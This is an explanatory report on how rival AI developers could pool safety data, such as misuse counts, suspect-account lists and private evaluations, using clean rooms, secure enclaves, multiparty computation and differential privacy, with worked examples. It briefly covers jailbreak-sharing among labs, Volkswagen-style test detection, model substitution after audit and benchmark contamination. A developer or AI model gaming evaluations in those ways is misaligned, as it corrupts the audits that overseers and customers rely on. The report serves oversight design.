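# Clean rooms, secure enclaves and privacy-preserving computation for shared AI safety analysis

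## What AI developers want to compute together, and what each must keep secret

Privacy-preserving computation is a family of methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their information. Cryptographers laid its foundations in the 1980s, and employers have since used it to measure a city's gender pay gap without disclosing their payrolls. The companies that build the largest AI models also have reason to want it, because each holds records of misuse, test results and models that would be more useful for safety work if others could analyse them too, but treats much of this material as a trade secret.

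Suppose three rival developers, A, B and C, each count the confirmed attempts in one quarter to misuse their models for the same kind of attack, such as writing ransomware. A counts 40, B 25 and C 15. All three want to know the total, 80, because it would help them judge how common the attack has become, but none is willing to reveal its own count. A has the most to lose, because a reader who saw only its count could not tell whether it reflected weak safeguards, more customers or a more thorough search for abuse.

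The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The six companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Members share the material itself, and agreed rules limit what recipients may do with it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still lists ways of sharing incidents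 without exposing proprietary information as work to be done.

### Four joint tasks

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways rival developers could cooperate, including joint testing, disclosing incidents and near-misses, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause development. It adds that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from cooperation that would do demonstrable good. A computation could replace disclosure in four tasks.

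Adding up statistics is the simplest joint computation. Each developer holds a number, and a leak could damage its reputation, weaken its advantage over rivals or lead to a lawsuit. A precedent outside AI is SCRAM, a platform for measuring the cost of cyberattacks that MIT researchers presented in 2020. As MIT News reported in *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven companies with 50,000 employees on average contributed data on 50 security incidents. The researchers worked out which failures had cost the most money without seeing any company's records. Companies normally keep such incidents quiet, partly to protect their public image and partly because competitors might learn how they defend themselves.

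SCRAM used secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. Many such protocols begin with secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. SCRAM also used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting them. These methods cannot correct a bad definition. If A counts every suspicious account and C counts only those that a human reviewer has confirmed, the total of 80 adds counts of different things. The Frontier Model Forum gives the same warning about vaguely defined incidents.

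Three American security agencies gave a reason for the second task, matching lists, in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American models on a large scale, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many providers and platforms "to avoid single-point detection". A single developer may therefore see too little of the pattern to recognise it, and the agencies recommended that providers correlate their observations.

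Each developer holds a list of suspect accounts, payment details or network addresses, and wants to know which entries also appear on other developers' lists. The remaining entries belong to the developer's own customers, some of them presumably innocent. A rival who read the whole list would learn who those customers are and what the developer's detectors pick up. Private set intersection is a protocol that reveals which entries two lists share and hides the rest. A data clean room is a broader service whose operator analyses several parties' data under agreed query rules and releases only permitted results.

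Testing one party's model with another party's questions is harder, because both sides have secrets to keep. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or is inclined to do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists the secrets involved. The developer's secrets include the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train at the time, and a thief who copies a model's weights has most of what it takes to run it. The paper also lists the architecture, the training methods and data, and the details of the safeguards, which would help an attacker get round them.

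The evaluator's main secret is its set of questions. Once the developer has seen them, they may end up in the training data of its next model, which then scores well because it was trained on the questions. This is called benchmark contamination, and it makes the test much less informative. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that test a model's skill at cyberattacks. The scoring method is worth hiding too. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the system throughout.

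They also define the conflict formally. Let P be the set of things the developer wants to keep private, and R the set of things the evaluator needs from the developer. A privacy problem exists if P ∩ R is not empty. Let P′ be the evaluator's secrets and R′ the developer's needs. The problem is mutual if P′ ∩ R′ is not empty either. The model's weights are in P ∩ R whenever the evaluator wants to look inside the model. The evaluator's questions are in P′ ∩ R′ because the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to watch what the evaluator asks.

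Developers can already see most outside evaluators' questions, because the evaluators send them to the developer's own machines through much the same interface that customers use. The evaluators have only the developer's word that it keeps no record. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. However, after an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the method in advance. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access for the evaluator would bring many of the benefits of such openness with less loss of independence, even if the evaluator then has to rediscover some things the developer already knows.

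The most developed tool for this task is the secure enclave, a hardware-isolated, encrypted part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read. It comes with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software the enclave is running. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Google DeepMind and its partners have used enclaves for a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

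The last task is to prove a claim about a model. Suppose an auditor has approved a model and a hospital now pays for its answers. The hospital sees only the answers, not the weights, so it cannot tell whether they come from the audited model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may have a motive to substitute another version, because the one that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. Giving the hospital the weights would let it check, but would put the developer's most valuable asset at risk. Instead, the developer could use a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a model or dataset without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could then tie each answer to the audited model's fingerprint.

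### Curious parties, cheats and colluders

How much protection any of these tools gives depends on what the other participants are prepared to do. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. A semi-honest B would enter its true 25, but keep every message and search them all afterwards for clues to A's figure. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol. It might send A one value and C another, or stop as soon as it has the total, before the others get theirs. Protection against malicious parties generally takes more computation, but it can matter even when the participants are large companies with contracts and reputations to protect, because an intruder might take over B's server.

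Collusion is when parties who are supposed to act separately pool what each has received. Many protocols specify how many colluders they can withstand, but some leaks occur regardless of that limit. If B and C share their figures after learning the total, they can work out A's count by subtraction (80 − 25 − 15 = 40). Even without colluding, each developer learns something, since C can work out that A and B had 65 between them. With only two developers the exercise would be pointless, because each could find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

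The standard test of security compares a protocol with an imaginary, incorruptible helper who takes each figure in private and returns only the total. The protocol is secure if attackers can achieve nothing against it that they could not also achieve against the helper. B and C could also recover A's 40 from the helper's total, so the leak comes from the decision to publish an exact sum of three numbers. The helper would also accept a false figure, so false inputs need a separate remedy.

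### Structured transparency

Hiding inputs is thus only one of several things the three developers need. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for describing the rest. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who should know what, when they should know it and what they may do with it. Older examples include the secret ballot, which makes the count public while keeping each vote private, and the sniffer dog, which can clear a suitcase without anybody looking through the clothes. The framework builds on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people care more about whether information flows appropriately for its setting than about restriction as such.

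Without special tools, the developers would face three obstacles. The first is that data can be copied. Once A has emailed its 40 to B and C, it can no longer control who sees the number. A contract may provide penalties for a leak, but nothing technical prevents one.

Bundling is the difficulty of sharing one fact without revealing others attached to it. Trask and colleagues give the example of a driving licence. A customer who shows one to prove her age at a bar also reveals her name and address, but nobody would trust a date of birth cut out of the card. A has the same problem with its figure of 40. B has little reason to believe it without the supporting case files, but those contain customers' messages and evidence of how A detects abuse.

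The usual solution is for a neutral third party, perhaps an accountant or an industry body, to collect the three figures and announce 80. This creates the recursive oversight problem, because the third party now knows more than any of the developers and somebody has to oversee it too. Bucknall and colleagues, who consider such an intermediary for model testing, add that it would be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control over the process.

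Against these obstacles Trask and colleagues set five properties, which they illustrate with a letter.

Input privacy means that the people and machines that process the information cannot read it. The developers get their total, but each developer's figure (40, 25 or 15) stays hidden from the other developers and from whoever runs the computer. Multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves are all meant to provide input privacy.

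Output privacy concerns what a recipient can work out from the result. The subtraction by B and C violates output privacy, and it would be possible even if input privacy were perfect. The main technical remedy is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that a published result barely depends on any one protected record.

Input verification corresponds to the signature. A and C want to know that the 25 came from B, which a digital signature can establish. To check that B counted properly, they would also need evidence about B's records, ideally in a form that does not reveal the records.

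Output verification gives the developers grounds for believing that 80 is the sum of the figures they submitted, computed by the program they agreed on, and that nobody altered the result along the way.

Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement. Suppose the three have agreed to one total per quarter, and C later asks for weekly totals or for the largest of the three figures. If the operator can grant the request alone, the other guarantees offer little protection. SCRAM used a form of flow governance. According to MIT News, each company had to use its own secret key before anybody could unlock the answer.

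Not every case needs all five. In their example of household electricity meters, Trask and colleagues leave out both kinds of verification because nobody there gains by corrupting the data. Competing developers have less reason to assume that. A developer that underreported misuse of its models would make the whole industry's problem look smaller, and nobody could trace the error to it.

### The framework applied to AI governance

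Three years later, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) applied the framework to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They added a fourth obstacle, the edit problem: a party that stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. In AI, this includes a developer changing a model after its audit. They propose a public registry of models and audits, with cryptographic evidence that a customer's answers come from the registered model.

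They described four other uses. Outside researchers could examine a model without receiving a copy of it. A developer could check the quality of its model's output in, say, a therapy app without reading the patients' conversations. Regulators might rely on a network that runs tests from different interest groups on the developer's machines and returns the results to the auditors. And several parties could govern a model jointly. This last use is the closest to the case of the three developers, because it includes a consortium whose members pool information about safety and accidents. The source of each report would stay anonymous, but members could verify that it came from, for example, an employee of a given institution. They had in mind a recent case in which users posted many screenshots on Twitter of odd behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, some of them doctored, and readers could not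 tell which were real.

Bluemke and colleagues proposed which tools to use for each purpose, but did not measure any tool's overhead on a large model. The closest thing to a trial they could cite was a project under the Christchurch Call, an initiative of governments and technology companies, that was meant to let outside researchers audit recommendation algorithms at Twitter and Microsoft. They also wrote about outside scrutiny mainly from the model owner's side. Under their proposal, the owner's weights stay private and the researcher gets proof that the owner ran the requested test unaltered, but they barely discussed whether the owner may read the test. Bucknall and colleagues found the same gap in later proposals for private auditing, several of which assumed that the developer sees the whole audit.

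More practically, Bluemke and colleagues urged the field to agree on open, compatible standards early, much as the internet's builders did, before separate products became established and one company came to own the system. An audit is of little use to a hospital if the software that records it cannot communicate with the software that serves the model.

### Whether the trade-off disappears

The 2020 paper's title suggests that privacy and transparency need not trade off, and its abstract calls the barriers "less fundamental than they often appear". In the body of the paper, Trask and colleagues write more cautiously that privacy is in tension with verification and that the copy problem can never truly be solved. They say the tools move the frontier of what is possible, so that a given amount of privacy requires giving up less usefulness than before. Descriptions of the 2026 tests differ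 in the same way. Isaac and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, say that double-blind evaluations eliminate the old compromise between exposing questions and exposing weights. OpenMined is the non-profit whose software coordinated the tests, and its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* refers only to moving the frontier.

The three-developer sum supports the careful version. Before these tools existed, somebody had to see all three figures to add them. Cryptography removes that need, but it doesn't change what the total itself reveals. Adding noise could hide that information, but enough noise to hide whether A had 40 cases or 10 would distort the total by a similar amount.

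SCRAM ran into this difficulty with real companies. Its cryptography kept every contribution hidden during the computation, but the published aggregates still revealed sensitive information about individual participants. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, showed this using linear programming, a standard method for finding the values that fit a set of constraints. Magrefty also found existing privacy techniques inadequate for such a small group and proposed two new ones. One turns each number into a series of yes-or-no questions and randomises some of the answers, and the other groups similar values and publishes a summary of each group. Both give up some detail to protect privacy. The finding is directly relevant to AI because the Frontier Model Forum is similarly small, with six members to SCRAM's seven companies.

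Privacy-preserving computation is also inefficient. Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, and that multiparty computation needs less but sends far more messages between the parties. OpenMined, which has built such systems for nearly a decade, reports more mundane obstacles: company firewalls, partners who update their software at different times, and the difficulty of writing code to run on another organisation's data that the programmer isn't allowed to see.

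A well-enforced information flow can still be harmful, and Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic". For example, the three developers could use the protocol that adds up attacks to compute the average of their planned prices, a sort of exchange that worries antitrust authorities.

The framework also leaves open whether any particular tool provides the guarantees it lists for a joint analysis. Trask and colleagues group secure enclaves, multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption together under input privacy, but each requires the three developers to trust something different. With an enclave, they trust the maker of the chip. With multiparty computation, they trust that not too many of the parties running it will pool their pieces of the data. With homomorphic encryption, they trust whoever holds the key.

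## Data clean rooms and limits on what results reveal

Using a data clean room requires the three developers to trust the company that runs it, because that company's software reads all their records. The usual customers are advertisers. For instance, a newspaper and a grocery chain may want to know how many subscribers bought a product after seeing it advertised, but neither will hand over its customer list.

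Data clean rooms vary widely in how much protection they offer. In a primer for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Massey (2024) describes rooms that rely on a contract alone, rooms that also filter inputs and outputs, rooms built to match identities, and rare custom systems that use cryptography such as multiparty computation. Massey calls a contract plus filters the minimum viable approach in most industries. Participants in such a room still pool their data, and the analysis runs on essentially raw records.

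### From upload to result

Suppose A, B and C each bring a table of last quarter's misuse incidents, with one row per incident, and want the total.

Participants begin by linking their tables to the room. At AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the tables stay in their owners' storage. AWS's software reads them for each query, then deletes its temporary copy. Participants using Databricks, a data-analysis company, share their tables with a "central clean room", an isolated environment that Databricks manages and in which no participant has administrator rights. Either way, the rows pass through the operator's machines. AWS allows up to five participants per room and Databricks up to ten, so the six members of the Frontier Model Forum could not all join the same AWS room.

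If the developers also want to know which accounts appear in more than one table, the room has to match records. AWS builds a table that maps one participant's identifiers to another's, and nobody in the collaboration can view it unless all of them agree. The simplest matching methods compare scrambled versions of identifiers such as email addresses, so a stray full stop in one copy is enough to lose the match, as Massey points out. Participants can also abuse the matching. Keegan's *What Are “Data Clean Rooms”?* lists attacks that an advertising-industry guide tells clean-room users to guard against, including the "dictionary" attack, which involves trying many guesses. B could load a long list of addresses it is merely curious about and see which of them A has flagged.

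In AWS's clean rooms, one participant writes the queries, and the data owners choose among three types of rule to restrict them. An aggregation rule allows only statistics such as sums and counts, a list rule allows only the overlap between tables, and a custom rule lets owners approve a specific query before it runs. Databricks requires every participant to approve the code, and any edit cancels the approval. However, Databricks' *Security*, a guide for companies that build products on its clean rooms, recommends a "hidden asset" mode for proprietary methods, in which the other side approves the inputs and outputs without seeing the code. Rivals who accepted that mode would lose their best chance to spot a query designed to extract their data.

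The room then checks whether each result covers enough people. According to AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds*, a data owner can set the minimum anywhere from 2 to 100,000. Google's clean room for advertisers, Ads Data Hub, requires 50 users for most reports and 10 for reports that use only clicks and conversions. In an example from Google's *Privacy checks*, a campaign seen by 48 people is left out of the results. If each incident in the developers' tables involved a different person, a room with a minimum of 50 would release the total of 80 and withhold A's 40. But according to AWS's *Considerations and limitations*, AWS does not enforce the minimum on a plain count of one table, so a query that counted the rows in A's table would return 40 unless A had blocked it in some other way.

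Finally, the room sends the permitted results to the agreed recipients, who don't have to include the participant that wrote the query. Both companies also keep logs so that A can later check who ran what.

Databricks calls its model "no-trust", meaning that no participant has more power than another. Participants still have to trust Databricks, whose employees have no standing access to the central room but can enter production systems through an audited emergency procedure with temporary credentials. AWS offers an option to keep data encrypted during some analyses, and some operators run clean rooms inside secure enclaves to limit what their own staff can read.

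Amazon and Google operate clean rooms, but both also build large AI models. Other AI developers that used either company's clean room to share incident records would be putting those records on a competitor's machines.

### The FTC staff's warning

In November 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, wrote in *Data Clean Rooms: Separating Fact from Fiction* that most clean-room services "are not privacy preserving" by default. Protection comes from constraints on the analysis and on what may leave the clean room, and companies must configure each constraint deliberately. The staff added that services often start by giving both parties full access to all the data, which makes mistakes serious, and that each additional system with access to a dataset is another place it can leak from.

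The industry conceded much of this. In AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners*, Matt Karasick of LiveRamp, which sells clean-room software, agreed that a clean room is no "guarantee of anything". But he objected to calling clean rooms a way of sharing data, because their purpose is to avoid sharing records, and said that a properly used room leaves an audit trail proving that it enforced its policies. Lauren Wetzel, chief executive of the rival firm InfoSum, argued that vendors misuse the label and that a true clean room has its privacy technology turned on by default. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group that had asked the FTC to investigate, called clean rooms a tactic for convincing "uninformed regulators" that privacy is protected.

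The FTC post is a staff opinion with no legal force. It names no clean-room service and gives no count to support the word "most". However, the vendors' documentation supports its main point. Databricks does not automatically enforce minimum group sizes or add noise, so whoever writes the analysis has to build these in. Snowflake, another data company, offers noise as an option that customers can switch off to save money. If an administrator has suspended the background process that supports it and somebody later turns the option on, the protection "will appear to work, but will no longer be secure". The claim about full access fits Databricks less well, since its participants can see one another's column names but not the rows. Karasick's audit trail can prove that a room applied its rules, but not that the rules were well chosen.

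No AI developer has publicly reported using a clean room for safety data, but OpenAI has used one for research on its customers. The introduction to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) mentions a "secure data clean room protocol" for analysing the employment and education of a sample of users in aggregate. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of information about threats and jailbreaks most resembles the type of clean room in Massey's scheme that relies only on a contract. Massey rates this type as high-risk even in the best case because nobody can verify compliance by technical means.

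### How correct answers leak

Even in a perfect clean room, B and C could together find A's count by subtracting their own counts from the total (80 − 25 − 15 = 40). Query rules would not prevent this, because the total is the one result everyone approved.

Repeated queries increase the risk. In a differencing attack, someone runs two harmless-looking queries on groups that differ by one person or company, then subtracts one result from the other. In AWS's example, one query returns a sales department's total pay, 1,000,000, and another returns the total for everyone except Jane, 950,000, so Jane earns 50,000. Both queries pass the check on group size because each covers a large group.

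The same thing can happen to the three developers under a minimum of 50, this time without collusion. A asks for the total, 80, and then for the total without C's table, 65. Both exceed the minimum, and the difference is C's 15. A can then subtract its own 40 from the 65 to find that B had 25.

An attacker can also learn a participant's figure by asking the same question again after the data change. Suppose a fourth developer, D, joins a week later and the participants recalculate the total for the same quarter. If it rises from 80 to 92, everyone learns that D had 12 incidents. Cryptography does not prevent this. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) presents an encrypted system that hides the count and reveals only whether it has reached a threshold. Someone who asks before and after the data change can still learn whether the change moved the count across the threshold.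 The paper leaves it to others to add remedies such as noise or a limit on repeated queries.

Google tries to catch such attacks by comparing each new result with earlier ones. For example, it removes a row that differs from a previous result by a single user, and it limits how often a customer can use the same piece of data. These checks can make a legitimate report fail if the underlying data have changed since its last run. The operator also has to anticipate how an attacker might combine results. *DeSIA* (2025) shows that an attacker can infer people's characteristics from even a limited number of fixed statistics, without posing any queries. It also lists earlier attacks on systems that did add noise, including Diffix, a commercial product, and TableBuilder, a tool for official statistics. Some attacks on each of these two systems succeeded by exploiting how it generated noise.

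These failures reflect a general limit that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim established in 2003. As *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) recounts, an attacker who gets overly accurate answers to too many questions can reconstruct almost the whole database. A system that doesn't restrict questions needs noise that grows at least with the square root of the number of records. The solution is to limit the number of answers and calculate how much noise each one needs.

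### Differential privacy

Dwork and colleagues supplied the standard definition, first published in 2006. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a partly random result. Let x and x′ be any two datasets that differ by one record, and S any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for every such choice of x, x′ and S. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the presence of one record can change the probability of any outcome, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65. Suppose B thinks it an even chance that a particular incident is in A's records. Whatever the published result turns out to be, it can raise B's estimate from 50% to at most 62%.

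The guarantee holds however much B already knows, even if B has seen every record but that one. It doesn't stop anyone from learning about the group. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a study finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease, and a reader who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at high risk. The reader would have concluded the same if Alice had stayed out of the study, so differential privacy does not count this as a breach. It likewise allows the total to reveal that ransomware attempts are common, which is what the developers want to find out.

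A simple way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism, which adds one random number to the true answer. To use it, the developers need the sensitivity of their query, written Δ, which is the most that one record can change the answer. They then draw the noise Y from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with density

p(y) = (1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b), where b = Δ/ε.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b, where b is its scale. Adding or removing a record shifts the whole curve by at most Δ, so at any point the heights of the original and shifted curves differ by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). This factor equals e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies the definition.

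### Hiding an incident and hiding a company

The amount of noise the three developers need depends on what they want to hide. If they want to hide a single incident, which changes the total by 1, then ε = 0.5 calls for Laplace noise with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. Laplace noise stays within three times its scale about 95% of the time, so the published figure would usually be within 6 of the true total, between 74 and 86. That is accurate enough to judge how common the attack has become.

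Hiding a developer's whole count requires more noise. If the three developers agree in advance to cap each count at 100, one developer can change the total by as much as 100, and the noise scale becomes 100/0.5 = 200.

| What the noise hides | Sensitivity Δ | Scale b at ε = 0.5 | Standard deviation | Where a true total of 80 lands 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 74 to 86 |
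| One customer with up to 10 incidents | 10 | 20 | 28 | 20 to 140 |
| One developer with up to 100 incidents | 100 | 200 | 283 | −519 to 679 |

With a scale of 200 the published number is useless. About one time in three it would be negative.

A cap of 50 would halve the noise, but the standard deviation of 141 would still exceed the total. A cap just above A's true count would reduce it a little further but would reveal roughly what that count is. The developers could instead raise ε to 10. The standard deviation would fall to 14 and the total would become usable, but a result could then be 22,000 times as likely with A's true count as with some other count, which makes the privacy guarantee close to worthless.

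The noise that protects single incidents also does not protect the company that reported them. OpenDP's *Introduction to Differential Privacy (cont.)*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule that a procedure that is ε-private for one record is kε-private for a group of k records. For A's 40 incidents, kε is 40 × 0.5 = 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. If B and C subtract their 25 and 15 incidents from the noisy total, they will usually get A's count to within 6.

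Protecting an individual record therefore takes far less noise than hiding one firm among three. The noise needed to hide one developer stays the same however many take part, while the total grows with each developer that joins. If developers averaged 27 incidents each, about a hundred would have to take part before the noise's standard deviation fell to a tenth of the total. Fewer companies than that build frontier models. The same arithmetic also helps explain why Magrefty found existing techniques inadequate for SCRAM's seven companies.

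The three developers could use incident-level noise to protect their customers, but protecting themselves from one another would require another safeguard, such as an enforceable promise by B and C not to combine their figures. Without one, A would have to accept that B and C can estimate its count.

The choice of what to hide, which the US standards agency NIST calls the unit of privacy, matters as much as ε, but a vendor may advertise a value of ε without stating the unit. In the draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) warn that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if one protects a single event and the other a whole person. For example, a guarantee that covers one incident at a time gives much weaker protection to an attacker responsible for ten incidents.

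### The privacy budget

Another weakness of noise is that it averages out over repeated requests. If B could request the total 100 times with fresh noise of scale 2, the mean of the answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.28, and B could work out that the true total is 80. The definition accounts for this by adding up the privacy losses of successive answers, so 100 answers at ε = 0.5 each give a total of ε = 50.

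Participants therefore fix a maximum total loss, called the privacy budget. With a budget of 2, they can ask four questions at 0.5 each or twenty at 0.1, though the noise on each of the twenty is five times as large. They have to stop asking questions once the budget is used up. Nobody can recover the hidden data by processing the published answers further. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) calls this property post-processing immunity.

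Dwork and colleagues describe ε, the size of the budget, as "a parameter chosen by policy". OpenDP's slides recommend values between 0.01 and 1 for a good guarantee, while *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) treats anything up to 10 as meaningful. AWS's technical reference *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput* allows only whole numbers from 1 to 20, so a developer could not set a total budget of 0.5 there.

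At AWS, the participant that supplies the protected data sets the budget and the amount of noise per query. It can raise the budget at any time but cannot lower it once a partner has begun to query. It can also set the budget to renew every month. AWS's *Differential privacy policy* warns that renewal lets "arbitrary amounts of information" leak about rows that a partner queries month after month. Renewal suits companies that bring in new data each month, but it would eventually cancel the protection if the three developers kept querying the same incident archive.

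The developers would also have to decide whether to share one budget or have one each. Separate budgets seem fairer, since B cannot use up A's questions, but *Big Bird* (2025), a study of privacy budgets in web advertising, notes that privacy losses add up when the parties asking questions collude. Three developers with a budget of 2 each could together learn as much as one developer with a budget of 6.

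A more basic limitation of AWS's feature for this group is that, according to AWS, a participant that receives results cannot use differential privacy on its own tables. All three developers want the total, so none of them could turn the protection on. They could name an outside body as the only recipient, but AWS also does not allow joins between two suppliers' tables when both have the protection on, which rules out a protected comparison of their lists of suspect accounts. The design suits a company that lets another query its customer data, but rivals who all contribute data and all want the answer need something different.

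All these calculations use the central model of differential privacy, in which a trusted party, here the clean room operator, holds the true counts and adds the noise. Near and Darais point out that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee. In the local model, each developer adds noise before sharing its count, so the operator never sees a true count, but the total then contains noise from three sources instead of one. At a scale of 2 each, the standard deviation of the total rises from 2.8 to 4.9, which is still tolerable. However, with so little noise, the operator would still receive a number close to A's true count of 40. To hide the count itself from the operator, each developer would need to add noise of scale 200, which would raise the standard deviation of the total to about 490.

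Secure multiparty computation can add noise once to a total without any operator seeing the counts. It generally does not prevent differencing on its own, as *Differentially private quantum sensor networks* (2026) notes, but combining it with differential privacy can protect data better than either method alone.

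## Secure multiparty computation: a joint result without a shared machine

Secure multiparty computation lets the three developers get their total without showing their counts to a clean-room operator or anyone else. Each developer runs its own server, and the servers exchange numbers that look random. The arithmetic for a sum is simple enough to do by hand.

### Adding 40, 25 and 15 in secret

The developers agree to work modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits of every result. A, whose true count is 40, picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, say 312 and 507, and calculates the third number needed to bring the sum to 40. That number is 221, because 312 + 507 + 221 = 1,040, and the last three digits are 040. A keeps 312, sends 507 to B and sends 221 to C. B and C split their own counts the same way, and each developer adds up the three pieces it now holds.

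| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 312 | 507 | 221 | 40 |
| B's count | 110 | 640 | 275 | 25 |
| C's count | 901 | 77 | 37 | 15 |
| Column sum | 323 | 224 | 533 | 80 |

Each developer then announces its column sum. The three announcements add up to 1,080, so the total is 80.

B has seen one piece of A's count, 507, and one piece of C's, 77. Both are random numbers, so B learns nothing from them alone. From the announcements, B can work out that the pieces it never saw add up to 213 in A's column and 258 in C's. Adding all four numbers gives 1,055. Dropping the thousand leaves 55, the number of incidents A and C had combined. B could already have found that by subtracting its own 25 from the total.

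Suppose B and C collude. Before A's announcement, they hold 507 and 221 but not 312. The missing piece is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so A's count could be too, and no amount of computing power would narrow it down. Once A announces 323, they can subtract the 110 and 901 they sent to A, recover the 312 and work out that A's count is 40. But they could also get 40 by subtracting their own counts from the published total, so the protocol itself leaks nothing extra.

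A therefore doesn't have to trust its rivals to keep their pieces apart. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) explains that this way of splitting a value protects it even if every other party colludes, provided its owner runs one of the servers. But all the servers have to stay online until the calculation is finished. Adi Shamir's 1979 method can instead split A's count into three pieces, any two of which are enough to recover it. The calculation can then continue if one server is lost, but B and C could read A's count by pooling their pieces.

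The simple protocol is safe only if the parties are semi-honest. If A dishonestly announced 333 instead of 323, everyone would accept a total of 90. Protocols designed for malicious parties detect such tampering by attaching secret check values to the pieces, but they cannot verify that A's original 40 was true.

### Pay gaps and tax records

Sums like this one are enough for some useful statistics. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city's employers on equal pay, used multiparty computation from Boston University to measure the local gender pay gap. In 2017, 114 employers entered pay data covering about 167,000 employees. Each employer's web browser split the figures before sending them, so neither the university's server nor the council could read a company's payroll on its own. Employers had to trust that the university and the council would not combine their pieces,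 and that the code on the web page did what the researchers said.

In 2015, Estonian statisticians linked ten million tax records with half a million education records to find out whether students who took jobs were less likely to graduate on time. Three organisations each ran one of the servers, and neither the tax authority nor the education ministry had to show its records to the other. Linking records requires comparing them, which takes far more work than adding them up.

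### Why multiplication needs messages

Addition is cheap because each server can add its own pieces without contacting the others. Multiplication is different. Suppose an evaluator's question contains the number 6, A's model contains the weight 7, and two servers hold pieces of both. If the pieces of 6 are x₁ and x₂ and the pieces of 7 are y₁ and y₂, the product is

(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

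The first server can calculate x₁y₁ and the second can calculate x₂y₂. Neither has both numbers needed for x₁y₂ or x₂y₁, and sending each other the missing numbers would reveal the secrets.

The standard solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers prepared in advance. The servers receive pieces of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. They then reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are random, and use the identity

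xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

If a = 311 and b = 204, then c = 444 modulo 1,000, d = 695 and e = 803. The four terms are 444, 780, 733 and 85, which add up to 2,042, or 42 modulo 1,000. Since d and e are now public, each server can calculate its piece of the answer alone.

Each multiplication therefore requires an exchange of messages and a fresh set of random numbers. In many fast systems, a dealer prepares those numbers. The dealer is an extra party that knows a and b, so if it also saw the servers' messages, it could add 311 to 695 and recover the evaluator's 6.

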